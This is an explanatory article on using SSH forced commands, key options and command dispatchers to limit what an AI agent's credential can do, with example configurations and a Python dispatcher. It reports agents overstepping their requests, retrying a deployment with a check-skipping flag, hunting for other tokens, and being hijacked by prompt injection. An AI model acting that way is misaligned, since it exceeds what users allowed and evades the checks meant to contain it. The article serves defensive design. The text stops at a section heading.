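# SSH Forced Commands as a Model for Limiting What an AI Agent's Credential Can Do

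## What a forced command is and why it is proposed for AI agents

A forced command is a setting on an SSH server that ties a login key to one command. When someone connects with that key, the server runs that command, even if they requested a different one. The standard example is a nightly backup, in which one machine logs in to another to copy its files and needs no other access. Some people who run AI agents now propose the same setting for their agents, whose logins often allow far more than the task requires.

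SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it over an encrypted connection. A server program on the remote computer, sshd, waits for connections, checks each user's identity and starts whatever the user requests.

### How a key opens an account

Most automated SSH logins use a pair of keys instead of a password. The private key is a secret file the user keeps. The matching public key is stored on the server in a file named authorized_keys, which belongs to one account and lists one key per line. According to the guide *What is SSH Public Key Authentication?*, the server then admits anyone who can prove they have the private key.

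The proof is a digital signature. The client signs the current session's identifier and some other data with the private key and sends the result, as Fujitsu describes in its OpenSSH documentation. The server looks in authorized_keys for the corresponding public key and checks the signature against it, so the private key never crosses the network.

The client can then ask for an interactive session or a single command, and sshd runs either one with the powers of the account. The signature proves that the client may log in, but it doesn't limit what the client can do afterward. According to Debian's manual page for authprogs, a tool that filters SSH commands, a trusted key can by default be used to run anything on the system, including commands its owner never needed. If the account is root, the administrator's account, the key gives control of the whole machine.

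The manual page for the server program, OpenBSD's *sshd*, has an example of a line in authorized_keys that works differently:

```
restrict,command="dump /home" ssh-rsa ...
```

Whenever someone logs in with this key, sshd runs `dump /home`, which backs up the users' home directories, and ignores any command the client sent. The `restrict` option turns off the other features of an SSH connection, such as relaying network traffic through the server.

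Without the part before `ssh-rsa`, the same key would open the account completely.

### What changes when the client is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to carry out a task. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent as one or more generative models and the software around them, called scaffolding, that lets a model use tools.

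The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as "run this command on the server". The scaffolding runs the function and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next tool call. This repeats until the task is finished. If a tool call reaches another machine or an online service, the scaffolding has to present a credential, a secret such as a private key or an API token that proves who is making the request. The server can check the credential, but it has no access to the model, the user's instructions or the reason for the request.

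Unlike an ordinary backup script, an agent running this loop may act on instructions it finds in the web pages, emails and files it reads, because they enter the model as text alongside the user's instructions. Prompt injection is text in such material that gets the agent to follow someone else's instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email containing a malicious prompt that leads a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and it advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

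That advice is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job needs. The main benefit they gave was limiting "the damage that can result from an accident or error", rather than stopping intruders.

### Damage without an attacker

Much of the case for restricting agents rests on the risk of accidents and errors. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asked an agent he had written to open an SSH connection from his laptop to his desktop. The agent searched the network, found the desktop and logged in with Shlegeris's own keys. Shlegeris expected it to stop there, but it went on to upgrade the system's software, including the kernel (the core of the operating system), and then edited the configuration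 that controls how the machine starts. After a reboot the desktop no longer started. Thomas Claburn covered the incident for The Register, and Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* carries his account.

The headline is a little unfair to the agent, which did not promote itself. The key opened an account that could already act as administrator, so the server was set up to allow every step the agent took. Shlegeris did let it continue because he was amused, but by his account only after it had upgraded the system and edited the boot configuration. He had only asked it to connect. A separate key with a harmless forced command, such as one that prints the machine's name, would have let the agent connect without letting it make any of those changes.

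Such incidents do not seem limited to homemade agents or older models. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws on an internal log of incidents with the company's coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches (separate lines of work on a piece of software) on the shared remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. The log also includes attempted changes to the structure of a live production database.

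Anthropic gives four reasons an AI agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve to finish the task. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Someone may have hijacked it by prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic reported that it did not currently see this in practice. Only prompt injection requires an attacker, and NIST likewise lists the behaviour of "uncompromised models" as a security risk in its own right.

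The best available figure for how often agents take harmful actions that users didn't ask for is partial. It comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. Where users approved each action by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a seriously harmful action, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. In auto mode, where a second AI model screens the actions instead, the share was 2.4%. These shares don't give a rate for ordinary use, because the sessions already looked suspicious and a model did the grading. They also don't separate actions caused by injected instructions from those the agent took on its own initiative. But they show that harmful actions nobody had clearly requested got through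 under both kinds of review.

An operator can use two different defences together: reviewing an action before it runs and limiting what a credential can do. *Scoped privileged-command key (SSH forced-command allowlist)*, a set of instructions for agents that manage virtual machines, says that approval determines whether an action goes ahead, while the key limits what is physically possible.

### Four properties to compare

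Four properties make the forced command a possible model for limiting AI agents. Permission rules, API tokens and other limits can be judged on the same properties.

A forced command is written on the same line as the public key, so it limits that key and no other. An administrator can keep an unrestricted key to the same account while the agent's key can do only one thing. The limit holds whichever model is running, whatever instructions it has been given, and even if a thief copies the key to another computer. This works only if the agent has its own key, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends. Shlegeris's agent did not have one. A limit on one key also does not restrain an agent that finds another. In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

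The SSH server, sshd, enforces the forced command on the remote machine, outside the software that runs the agent. In another incident from the same log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. A client has no such option with a forced command. The server's owner can change the rule by editing authorized_keys, but O'Reilly's *Public-Key-Based Configuration*, a section of a handbook on SSH, warns that the server reads the file only when someone logs in, so a connection that is already open keeps its old permissions.

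When a key has a forced command, sshd runs that command whatever the client requests. If a client with the backup key asks to delete a file, the server runs the backup rather than sending back a refusal, and the deletion never happens even if nobody foresaw it. Saltzer and Schroeder called blocking everything that isn't explicitly permitted "fail-safe defaults", and argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to permit a necessary action, the job fails and they soon find out, but if they forget to forbid a dangerous one, they may not find out until the damage is done.

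The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre includes a scenario that shows the difference. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. A list of forbidden actions would have needed an entry for firewall logs. A key that could only start the installation of approved patches would have needed no such foresight. (The same guidance warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists, lists of permitted actions, may give agents too much access. Outdated ones certainly can, when an entry outlives its purpose. A list that is merely incomplete should err the other way and refuse too much.)

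sshd does not run the command that the client asked for, but it saves the text of that command in a variable named SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND. The forced command can ignore that text, as `dump /home` does, or read it and decide what to do. This lets ordinary code check an agent's request before any of it is carried out. That code can be short enough for a person to check line by line, which Saltzer and Schroeder thought essential for any protection mechanism, since normal use won't reveal its errors. The protection depends on this code being correct. OpenBSD notes that sshd runs all commands through the account's shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and a forced command that passes the client's text to a shell to execute removes the limit.

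The text also doesn't show why the agent sent it. A request to restart a web server looks the same whether the user wanted it, the agent misread its instructions, or text on a web page prompted it. The server can therefore block every forbidden request without working out which of Anthropic's four causes is behind it, but it also can't tell a sensible use of a permitted command from a harmful one.

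### Which jobs fit on a list

Whoever sets up a forced command must know, before the agent starts, what the agent will need to do. For some jobs this is easy. Backing up a directory takes one command, and cloning, reconfiguring and starting a particular virtual machine takes about three. Other jobs are given as a goal in ordinary language, such as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's example, "minimise downtime for this server". The right commands then depend on what has gone wrong, which nobody knows when the list of allowed commands is written. The Centre counts the ability to pursue underspecified objectives like this among the things that set agents apart from earlier language-model systems.

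One objection is that a job predictable enough to fit on a list doesn't need an agent. A plain script would do the same thing every time and could not fall for a phishing email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly tells organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, since these may carry less risk. The objection seems right for the nightly backup, where a script is the better tool.

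It is weaker where the actions are few but choosing among them takes judgement. An agent that looks after a web service might need only to read the logs, check the disk and restart one program. Working out from the logs whether a restart would help is hard to script, but it needs no further access to the server. The questions for forced commands are therefore which of agents' jobs someone can reduce to a list of actions in advance, and what should limit the agent in the others.

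## Restricting one key to one command

By the time sshd runs a forced command, it has already accepted the key and may also have accepted a request to relay network traffic for the client. A line in authorized_keys therefore usually needs other options besides `command`.

### From connection to command

sshd starts a separate process for each connection. This process agrees on encryption with the client, checks the client's signature and finds the public key in authorized_keys. The key options, which are the settings at the start of the key's line, apply from this point on. Some of them can end the login immediately, for example because the key has expired or the client is connecting from the wrong address.

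According to OpenBSD's manual, once the client has proved that it holds the key, it can request a terminal and several kinds of forwarding, which carry other traffic through the encrypted connection. It then asks to run an interactive shell, a single command, or a subsystem (a named service such as SFTP, which transfers files). A forced command replaces whichever of these three the client requests.

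The replacement takes only a few lines of OpenBSD's sshd source code. The program saves the client's command, replaces it with the forced command and continues as though the client had requested that one. It then switches to the account's privileges and sets up the environment, the named values that every program receives when it starts. The saved command goes into the environment as SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND. If the client requested a shell instead of sending a command, sshd leaves the variable unset, so a program that reads it must handle that case.

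sshd next moves to the account's home directory and runs the script `~/.ssh/rc`, if the account has one and no setting forbids it. Then it starts the account's login shell and hands it the forced command to execute. While the command runs, sshd passes data in both directions, and at the end it returns the command's exit status, a number that indicates success or failure.

sshd runs a forced command through the account's shell, so the account needs a working one. If nobody should log in to an account, administrators often set its shell to `/bin/false`, a program that does nothing and exits. Ordinary forced commands fail on such an account too. Pogner (2025), a Debian administrator, describes an exception in *[PATCH] documentation changes for no-pty and force-command*. If the forced command is `internal-sftp`, sshd runs its own built-in file-transfer server without starting the shell.

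One of the project's tests, OpenBSD's *key-options.sh* (2015), checks this substitution. The client logs in with a key that carries the option `command="echo bar"` and requests `echo foo`. The test passes only if the reply is "bar", so a refusal would count as a failure.

The substitution can mislead an AI agent. Suppose an agent asks to restart a web server, but its key forces a report on free disk space. The agent gets back a disk report and an exit status that indicates success, and could reasonably conclude that the restart worked. Whoever sets up the key should tell the agent what the key does.

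### Building the line

The disk report makes a convenient example, since the command `df -h` prints free space and changes nothing. The shortest line that forces it is:

```
command="/bin/df -h" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... disk-check
```

The options come first, then the key type, the key itself and a comment that sshd ignores. Commas separate the options, which may contain spaces only inside double quotes. Using the full path `/bin/df` keeps the shell from searching for `df` and perhaps finding a different program.

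With this line, the client can't open a shell, transfer files or run anything except `df`, but it can run `df` any number of times. OpenBSD's *sshd_config*, the manual page for the server's configuration file, gives a default limit of ten open sessions per connection, but the client can connect again.

The line also does not restrict the command's input, since sshd passes along whatever the client sends. `df` ignores its input, but a text editor or database client acts on it, and many such programs can start other programs. A forced command should therefore do one job and take no further instructions.

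The Linux edition of the *sshd_config(5)* manual warns that a client could also bypass a restricted environment by sending certain environment variables. By default, sshd accepts only the terminal type, and only when the client requests a terminal. A server with restricted keys should keep this default. The `environment` key option, which lets an administrator set a variable for one key, is also inactive unless the server's configuration enables it.

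### Why forwarding stays open

The largest gap in an `authorized_keys` entry that sets only a forced command is that it still allows forwarding. With TCP forwarding, a client can have sshd open a connection from the server to another address and relay data over it. An agent whose key is meant only for reporting disk space could then reach a database that accepts connections only from the server. The database may still require a password, but its network restriction no longer keeps the agent out.

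The forced command doesn't prevent forwarding because forwarding doesn't run a command. Even if an administrator sets the number of sessions to zero, which prevents every shell and subsystem session, the server will still forward traffic.

ForceCommand, the equivalent of the `command` option in the server's configuration file, also does not disable forwarding. In April 2026, OpenSSH (2026) added a warning about this to the manual with version 10.3. Under the new text, which ManKier's *sshd_config* reproduces, administrators should disable forwarding explicitly, either one kind at a time or all at once with the DisableForwarding setting. ForceCommand's behavior did not change, so anyone who had assumed that it blocked forwarding had a more open server than they thought.

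Turning off forwarding without a forced command doesn't achieve much either, so a key needs both limits. *sshd_config(5)* notes that users with a shell can install their own forwarding program.

### What restrict adds

The option `restrict` turns off forwarding and several other features together:

```
restrict,command="/bin/df -h" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... disk-check
```

Each feature also has an older option that turns it off separately, and a newer one that turns it back on after `restrict`.

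| Feature | Older option to turn it off | Option to restore it after `restrict` |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying network connections | `no-port-forwarding` | `port-forwarding` |
| Letting programs on the server use keys held by the client | `no-agent-forwarding` | `agent-forwarding` |
| Showing the server's graphical programs on the client's screen | `no-X11-forwarding` | `X11-forwarding` |
| A terminal | `no-pty` | `pty` |
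| Running `~/.ssh/rc` at login | `no-user-rc` | `user-rc` |

(The "agent" in `agent-forwarding` is ssh-agent, a small program that holds a user's private keys. It has nothing to do with AI.)

In the older style, the disk-check line might begin `no-port-forwarding,no-X11-forwarding,no-agent-forwarding,no-pty`. This list omits `no-user-rc`, so sshd would still run the account's login script before the forced command. The line would also lack any restriction OpenSSH adds later, whereas OpenBSD promises to add future restrictions to `restrict`. This makes `restrict` closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

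Turning off the terminal also protects backups and other binary data from corruption, because a terminal can alter the bytes that pass through it.

If a job needs one of the features, the administrator can restore only that one. An example in the manual, `restrict,pty,command="nethack"`, restores the terminal so that the holder of the key can play a single text-based game. If a job needs a network connection, `port-forwarding` restores forwarding, `permitopen` limits the addresses the server will connect to for the client, and `permitlisten` limits the ports it will listen on for the client. The line needs both limits because `port-forwarding` restores forwarding in both directions.

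### Limiting where and when the key works

Neither `command` nor `restrict` affects who can use the key. Anyone who copies the private key can run the disk report from anywhere in the world. The option `from` accepts the key only from certain addresses, and `expiry-time` sets a date after which sshd no longer accepts it:

```
restrict,command="/bin/df -h",from="192.0.2.10",expiry-time="20270101Z" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... disk-check
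```

The `from` option takes a list of host names, addresses or address ranges. To use a stolen key, a thief would also have to connect from a listed host or address, which according to OpenBSD would mean compromising name servers or routers. But an agent in a cloud service may not have a fixed address, and a range wide enough to include it may include many other customers' machines.

The `from` option also does little against the dangers particular to AI agents. If a prompt injection hijacks an agent, or the agent misunderstands its task, the connection still comes from the agent's usual machine with its usual key. `from` limits the use of a stolen key, so the forced command has to limit what the agent can do in these other cases.

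`expiry-time` takes a date, optionally with a time. sshd interprets the value in the server's time zone unless it ends in Z, which stands for Coordinated Universal Time. An expired key can't start a new login, but expiry doesn't close open connections or undo anything already done with the key.

Two more options apply to keys on FIDO hardware tokens, which normally require a person to touch the token at each login. `no-touch-required` drops that requirement, and `verify-required` adds a PIN or a fingerprint. An unattended agent can use such a key only with `no-touch-required`. If the touch requirement stays in place, each touch serves as a simple form of approval, and the person knows in advance exactly what the login will run because the command is forced.

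The remaining options are `tunnel`, which assigns a particular virtual network device to a key that uses tunnels, and two that apply to certificates, `cert-authority` and `principals`.

### What restrict missed

Until August 2026, the `restrict` option did not block tunnel forwarding, although OpenBSD's manual describes the option as enabling "all restrictions". Tunnel forwarding joins two machines through virtual network devices, so that any kind of network traffic can pass between them. OpenSSH (2026) fixed the flaw in version 10.5, released on 11 August.

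The fix was incomplete. When version 10.6 was released on 6 October, OpenSSH (2026) reported that sshd had still not applied `restrict` properly to tunnels, a problem it described as separate from the earlier one. For about two months, an administrator who had upgraded in August would have been wrong to assume that `restrict` was fully fixed.

The practical risk was small on most servers because sshd refuses all tunnels unless an administrator enables them with the PermitTunnel setting. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-73283* (2026), a vendor's entry for the August flaw, gives it a severity score of 2.5 out of 10, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-73283 openssh* (2026) rates it medium. The low score seems fair for servers in general, but on a server that did use tunnels, a key meant to run one harmless command might also have opened a network connection.

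The older options would not have prevented this, since the manual lists none that turns off tunnels for a single key. Until OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) came out in April 2025, DisableForwarding did not turn off X11 or agent forwarding, although its documentation said it did, according to *JLSEC-2026-73* (2026), a security notice from the Julia programming language project. It also failed to override PermitTunnel until OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) corrected this in July 2026. So for a time, neither of the two settings meant to turn off all forwarding blocked tunnels, though leaving PermitTunnel at its default of "no" did.

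`restrict` applies "all restrictions", but only those that the installed version of sshd checks. It is still the better option, because an upgrade repairs every line that uses it without edits to the file. But it makes sense to also turn off PermitTunnel explicitly and to check that a server has both the August and the October fix. Upgrades can take weeks to arrive. Red Hat shipped the August fix for versions 9 and 10 of its Linux system on 21 September and for version 8 on 22 October, ten weeks after OpenSSH published it.

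Delays like that may be getting more dangerous. OpenSSH now releases versions more often because it receives many reports of flaws found by AI models, and different researchers have independently found some of the same ones. The newest version in OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) is 10.6p2, from 5 November. It fixes a password login bypass on some Linux systems but doesn't change key restrictions. Hansteen (2026), in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*, quotes the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller, who wrote that AI agents had rediscovered bugs quickly, "sometimes within hours".

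### The server's configuration

The password flaw is a reminder that a key line doesn't restrict the rest of the account, so someone who logs in with a password doesn't get the forced command. ForceCommand closes that gap, because sshd applies it however the client logged in. It is most useful in a Match block, a group of settings that apply only to certain users, groups or addresses:

```
Match User diskcheck
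    ForceCommand /bin/df -h
    DisableForwarding yes
    PermitTunnel no
    PermitTTY no
    PasswordAuthentication no
```

Here everyone who logs in as `diskcheck` gets the disk report, which suits an account that exists for one job. If a person needs an ordinary shell and an agent needs one command on the same account, it is better to set the command in the key line.

If several Match blocks apply to the same login, sshd uses the first value it finds for each setting, so a ForceCommand in an earlier block for a group can override one in a later block for a single user. Changes to sshd_config take effect only after sshd rereads the file, whereas sshd reads authorized_keys at every login.

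If `PermitRootLogin` is set to `forced-commands-only`, root can log in only with a key that has a `command` option. A full backup, which may need root access to read every file, can then run without giving anyone a root shell.

### Certificates

An SSH certificate can apply a forced command on many servers at once. The certificate consists of a user's public key, conditions on its use, and a signature over both from a certification authority, which is a key that the servers trust. The conditions include the names (called principals) for which the certificate is valid, a start time, an end time, and a set of "critical options", which can include a forced command. The specification that FreeBSD distributes requires a server to refuse any certificate with a critical option it doesn't recognise. A server that doesn't support forced commands would therefore refuse the certificate, which is safer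 than ignoring the limit and running whatever the client asked for.

With certificates, nobody has to add a line for each new key on each server, and access ends automatically when the certificate expires. The limit then depends on whoever issues the certificates. If the authority leaves out the forced command by mistake, the certificate gives access to the whole account unless the server imposes its own limit. An administrator can set one by adding key options to the `cert-authority` line, which identifies a trusted authority in authorized_keys. The `principals` option on that line limits which names sshd accepts.

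A blank field can be as risky as a missing command. Before OpenSSH 10.3, a certificate with an empty list of names matched every name in a `principals` option, so a certificate issued that way by mistake could be used to log in as any user who trusted the authority through that option. Since version 10.3, released in April 2026, an empty list matches nothing.

### When the limits disagree

An administrator can set a command in more than one of these places, and sshd doesn't simply choose the strictest.

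ForceCommand overrides the command on the key line. In the source code, sshd checks for ForceCommand first and uses the key's command only if it finds none. Suppose the agent's key forces `df -h`, and a colleague later sets a ForceCommand for the whole account that offers five maintenance actions. The agent's key can now run all five. SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND doesn't show the change because it holds only the client's request. To see it in the server's log, the administrator can raise the log level from the default to VERBOSE. sshd then records the text of each forced command and marks it "config" or "key-option" according to its source.

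If a certificate and a key line both contain a command, sshd accepts the certificate only when the two commands are identical. Even a harmless difference, such as `df -h` in one and `/bin/df -h` in the other, locks the client out, though someone will notice the failure. A ForceCommand on the server overrides the certificate's command just as it overrides the key's.

Other restrictions add up. If a certificate forbids forwarding and the key line forbids a terminal, the client gets neither.

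Settings with similar effects are not always equivalent, either. ForceCommand makes sshd skip `~/.ssh/rc`, while the `command` option on its own doesn't. Pogner found that one place in the code checked only the key's terminal setting, while another also checked the configuration file's, and asked the OpenSSH developers whether the key options and their counterparts in the configuration file were supposed to be identical. Writing out each restriction is safer than assuming that one setting implies another.

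### Keeping the account away from its own key list

By default, authorized_keys is in the account's home directory, and the account owns it. The forced command runs as the same account. If the command can write to files the client chooses, as a command for restoring backups might, the client can delete the restrictions from its own line or add a second key that has none. The client can then log in again and run any command as that account.

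The disk-check key is safe in this respect because `df` can't write files. If a key's command can write files, an AI agent is a risk even without an attacker. An agent intent on finishing its task, like the one in Anthropic's log that went looking for other tokens, might treat a restrictive line in `authorized_keys` as a fault to repair.

sshd has a safety check called StrictModes, but it addresses a different danger. It makes sshd reject the key file if other users can write to it, and the account itself is not another user. Making root the owner of authorized_keys doesn't solve the problem either, because the account still owns the directory and can replace the files inside it. There is also a second file to think of, since sshd by default reads authorized_keys2 as well.

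A better solution is to move the list out of the home directory altogether, with one line in the server's configuration:

```
AuthorizedKeysFile /etc/ssh/authorized_keys/%u
```

sshd replaces `%u` with the account's name and no longer looks in the home directory for keys. Root should own the new directory and the files in it, and the account should have permission only to read them.

Large organisations sometimes have sshd run a program, AuthorizedKeysCommand, that looks up keys in a central database. Root must own this program, but sshd checks the ordinary key files first and runs the program only if they contain no match. An account that can write to its own authorized_keys can therefore bypass the database, unless the administrator sets AuthorizedKeysFile to `none`.

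ForceCommand is a useful second barrier. It is set in a file that root owns, so a client that adds a new key still gets the forced command when it logs in with that key. However, some shells read a start-up file from the home directory before they run anything, so an account that can edit that file can add commands that run first. An account that exists only to run a forced command should therefore have no write access to its home directory.

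## Letting one key run several named commands

An agent that looks after a web service may have to check whether the service is running, read its logs and restart it, but sshd runs only one forced command per key. An administrator can give the agent a separate key for each job, or make the forced command a dispatcher, a program that reads the request in SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND and performs one of a few permitted actions.

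### Several keys or one

In May 2020, North American network operators argued on their mailing list about whether each job needs its own SSH key. Valdis Klētnieks wrote that a machine with a dozen different jobs needs a dozen key pairs, and that security always involves trade-offs. Matt (2020) replied that no trade-off was needed here, since a single key can start a script that checks each request against an approved list.

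Using one key for several commands gives up some advantages of having a dozen keys, one per command. With separate keys, no code has to interpret what the client sent, which removes a possible source of bugs. Each key can have its own expiry date, and the administrator can withdraw one action by deleting one line. A person could also keep the key for restarts on a hardware token that requires a touch, and let the agent use the other keys freely.

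A key with a fixed command can't take an argument, so reading the last 50 lines of a log and reading the last 200 would need two keys. The agent must also present the right key each time. Because of these inconveniences, some administrators don't bother with forced commands, as the developer raf pointed out in *sshdo* (2023). That would be the worst result. NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (2015) recommends a command restriction on every key for an automated process unless someone specially approves an exception.

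Separate keys also provide less isolation than they seem to when one agent holds them all. An attacker who hijacks the agent through prompt injection can use every key, and together the keys allow exactly what a dispatcher with the same list of commands would allow. For two or three fixed commands, separate keys are probably still better because they need no new code. Once the commands take arguments, a dispatcher is the only practical choice.

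Combining the two methods makes sense when there are several agents. Each agent gets its own key, and every key runs the same dispatcher but passes it a different agent name, as in `command="/usr/local/bin/ops-gate backup-agent"`. The client can't change the name because it comes from `authorized_keys`. The dispatcher can then look up what that agent may do and record which agent made each request.

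### How a dispatcher handles a request

O'Reilly's *Running root Commands via SSH*, a recipe from a Linux security handbook, contains a 20-line dispatcher script that accepts three words: `backups` starts a backup, `messages` prints the system log and `settime` sets the clock. It rejects anything else with "Permission denied". A request for `cat /etc/passwd` therefore fails, even though the script itself uses `cat` to print the log.

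The script checks only the first word of the request. If a client sent `backups /home`, the script would ignore `/home` and back up its usual directory, `/local/data`. This could mislead an agent in the same way as the forced disk report. A dispatcher for an agent should refuse any request unless it can account for every word.

A stricter dispatcher first splits the request into words at the spaces. However, sshd passes the whole request as a single string. According to Debian's *authprogs*, this means a program can no longer tell a space inside an argument from a space between two arguments. The easiest solution is to design the requests so that no argument contains a space.

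The first word then selects an action from a fixed table. This word should be a name the administrator made up, such as `logs`, not the name of a program.

Next, the dispatcher counts the arguments and checks each one. Each should either come from a fixed list, such as the names of five services, or be a whole number within a range. File names and search terms don't qualify, because nobody can list all their possible values. If an action needs a file, the administrator can give that file a short name and have the dispatcher fill in the path.

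If every check succeeds, the dispatcher starts the program by its full path and passes the arguments to the operating system as a list. It should not assemble a line of text for a shell to interpret. A shell gives characters such as `;` and `$` a special meaning, and without a shell they are ordinary characters. authprogs runs commands this way, so its users can't send pipelines, wildcards or several commands at once. (sshd still uses the account's shell to start the dispatcher itself, but the client has no influence on that line.)

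The dispatcher should log any other request, print an error message and exit with a failure status. By default, authprogs reports rejections to the client "to prevent confusion", according to its manual.

### A worked example

An operations agent for a small online shop may ask for the status of five services, restart two of them, and read the last 1 to 500 lines of four logs. The line in authorized_keys is short:

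```
restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/ops-gate" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... ops-agent
```

The dispatcher, `ops-gate`, fits on a page of Python (version 3.10 or later):

```python
#!/usr/bin/python3 -I
import os, re, sys, syslog

SERVICES = {"web", "api", "db", "queue", "mail"}
RESTARTABLE = {"web", "queue"}
LOGS = {"web":   "/var/log/shop/web.log",
        "api":   "/var/log/shop/api.log",
        "queue": "/var/log/shop/queue.log",
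        "mail":  "/var/log/shop/mail.log"}

def plan(request):
    match request.split(" "):
        case ["status", name] if name in SERVICES:
            return ["/usr/bin/systemctl", "is-active", name]
        case ["restart", name] if name in RESTARTABLE:
            return ["/usr/bin/sudo", "-n",
                    "/usr/bin/systemctl", "restart", name]
        case ["logs", name, n] if (name in LOGS
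                and re.fullmatch("[1-9][0-9]{0,2}", n)
                and int(n) <= 500):
            return ["/usr/bin/tail", "-n", n, LOGS[name]]

if __name__ == "__main__":
    request = os.environ.get("SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND", "")
    command = plan(request)
    syslog.syslog(("run " if command else "refuse ") + repr(request[:200]))
    if not command:
        print("Refused: not a permitted request", file=sys.stderr)
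        sys.exit(126)
    os.execve(command[0], command, {})
```

To read 200 lines of the web log, the agent runs `ssh ops@server logs web 200`. The function `plan` matches `logs`, looks up `web` in the table of logs, checks the number and returns the full `tail` command. If a request fits none of the three cases, `plan` returns nothing and the request is refused. An interactive login is also refused because it has no original command.

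The checks are deliberately strict so that each permitted request has exactly one spelling. The dispatcher refuses `logs web 0200` because of the leading zero, and it refuses any request with a double space. In the log entry, `repr` turns unprintable characters into visible codes, so a client can't insert a line break and forge a second entry. The *sshdo* manual describes a similar precaution.

The account `ops` has no right to restart anything by itself. It goes through sudo, a program that lets one user run certain commands as another, here as root. The sudo configuration should spell out both restart commands:

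```
ops ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart web, \
                         /usr/bin/systemctl restart queue
```

If a later edit to the dispatcher let through a request to restart the database, sudo would still refuse it.

### Reviewing the list

The agent can make 5 + 2 + 4 × 500 = 2,007 different requests, but a reviewer needs to make only twelve decisions, one for each of the five status checks, two restarts and four logs, and one about the 500-line limit.

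A test program can then generate all 2,007 permitted requests, pass them to `plan` and compare the results with the expected commands. This takes well under a second. The forbidden requests are unlimited, so no test can cover them all. A test can try near misses, such as 501 lines or a sixth service, but the reviewer has to check the rest by reading the code. `plan` can return a command in only three places, each a few lines long.

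Only the two restarts change anything, so they deserve most of the reviewer's time. The agent could restart the web server at the busiest hour, or fifty times in a row. Limiting which commands can run doesn't prevent someone from overusing them, as the sshdo manual acknowledges about its own allowlist. A dispatcher could add a limit, such as one restart per service every ten minutes. The other 2,005 requests only read data, but they could still do harm if a log contains passwords or customers' addresses, so the reviewer should check the four logs too.

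The number of different requests an agent can make is a poor measure of risk. If the administrator raised the limit from 500 lines to 5,000, the agent could make 18,000 more requests but would gain hardly any new power. Adding the database to the restart list would allow only one more request, but that request could take the shop offline.

The set is small enough for a reviewer to check in full. If `logs` accepted any name of 20 lower-case letters, digits, dots and hyphens, there would be about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> possible names. Instead of checking each name, the reviewer would have to work out which files the account could read, and the answer would change whenever someone added a file.

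### Ready-made filters

Free programs such as sshdo, authprogs and restricted-ssh-commands can replace a custom dispatcher. These three work with any command, and an administrator sets one up by naming it in the `command` option and listing the allowed commands.

| Program | What a request has to match | Default place of the list | Exit status after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| sshdo | A whole command, or a pattern in which only digits vary | `/etc/sshdoers` | 1 |
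| authprogs | A whole command, the start of one, or a regular expression | `~/.ssh/authprogs.yaml` | 126 |
| restricted-ssh-commands | A regular expression | `/etc/restricted-ssh-commands/` | 124, or 125 if there are no rules |

When sshdo refuses a command, it returns an exit status of 1. Many programs also return 1 when they fail, so an agent can't tell from the exit status alone whether its command ran and failed or never ran.

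sshdo is for administrators who don't yet know which commands their keys run. In its training mode, it runs every request and logs it. Its `--learn` option then turns the log into a draft list, and `--unlearn` finds entries that nobody has used lately. The manual advises against automating this completely, because an attack during training would end up in the draft.

Training mode seems a poor fit for an AI agent. It gives the agent access to the whole account during the trial, and the log then records everything the agent did, which may be more than it needed to do. `--unlearn` is more promising because it finds the outdated allowlist entries that the Australian Cyber Security Centre warned about. But it depends on old logs, which some systems keep for only four weeks, according to the manual. On those systems, a command that runs every quarter would look unused.

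authprogs compares the whole command by default, and this can trip up a language model. `ls -la`, `ls -al`, `ls -a -l` and `ls -l -a` all do the same thing, but authprogs treats them as four different commands, and a model might write any of them. Short invented names such as `logs web 200` avoid the problem, provided the agent's instructions list them.

An administrator can loosen the comparison by allowing extra words after a command, but it's easy to permit too much. According to its comment, one example rule in the authprogs manual lets a client start and stop a web server, but the rule accepts any words after the server's name. Like authorized_keys, the list is in the account's home directory by default, so the administrator should use `--configfile` to point to a file that root owns instead.

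Regular expressions are more precise, but people often get them wrong. The authprogs manual includes one that is meant to confine deletions to a single directory, and points out that it doesn't. The manual for Debian's *restricted-ssh-commands* recommends that patterns list the characters they allow, never the ones they exclude, because a list of exclusions is likely to miss a character that a shell treats specially. Patterns can also be too strict. One of the three samples in the same manual has an extra space, so it refuses the command it should allow unless the client sends two spaces. Sudo (2022), in an article on using regular expressions in its own configuration, acknowledges that the person who writes one may not understand it "later (or even the next day)".

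### Filters that know one program

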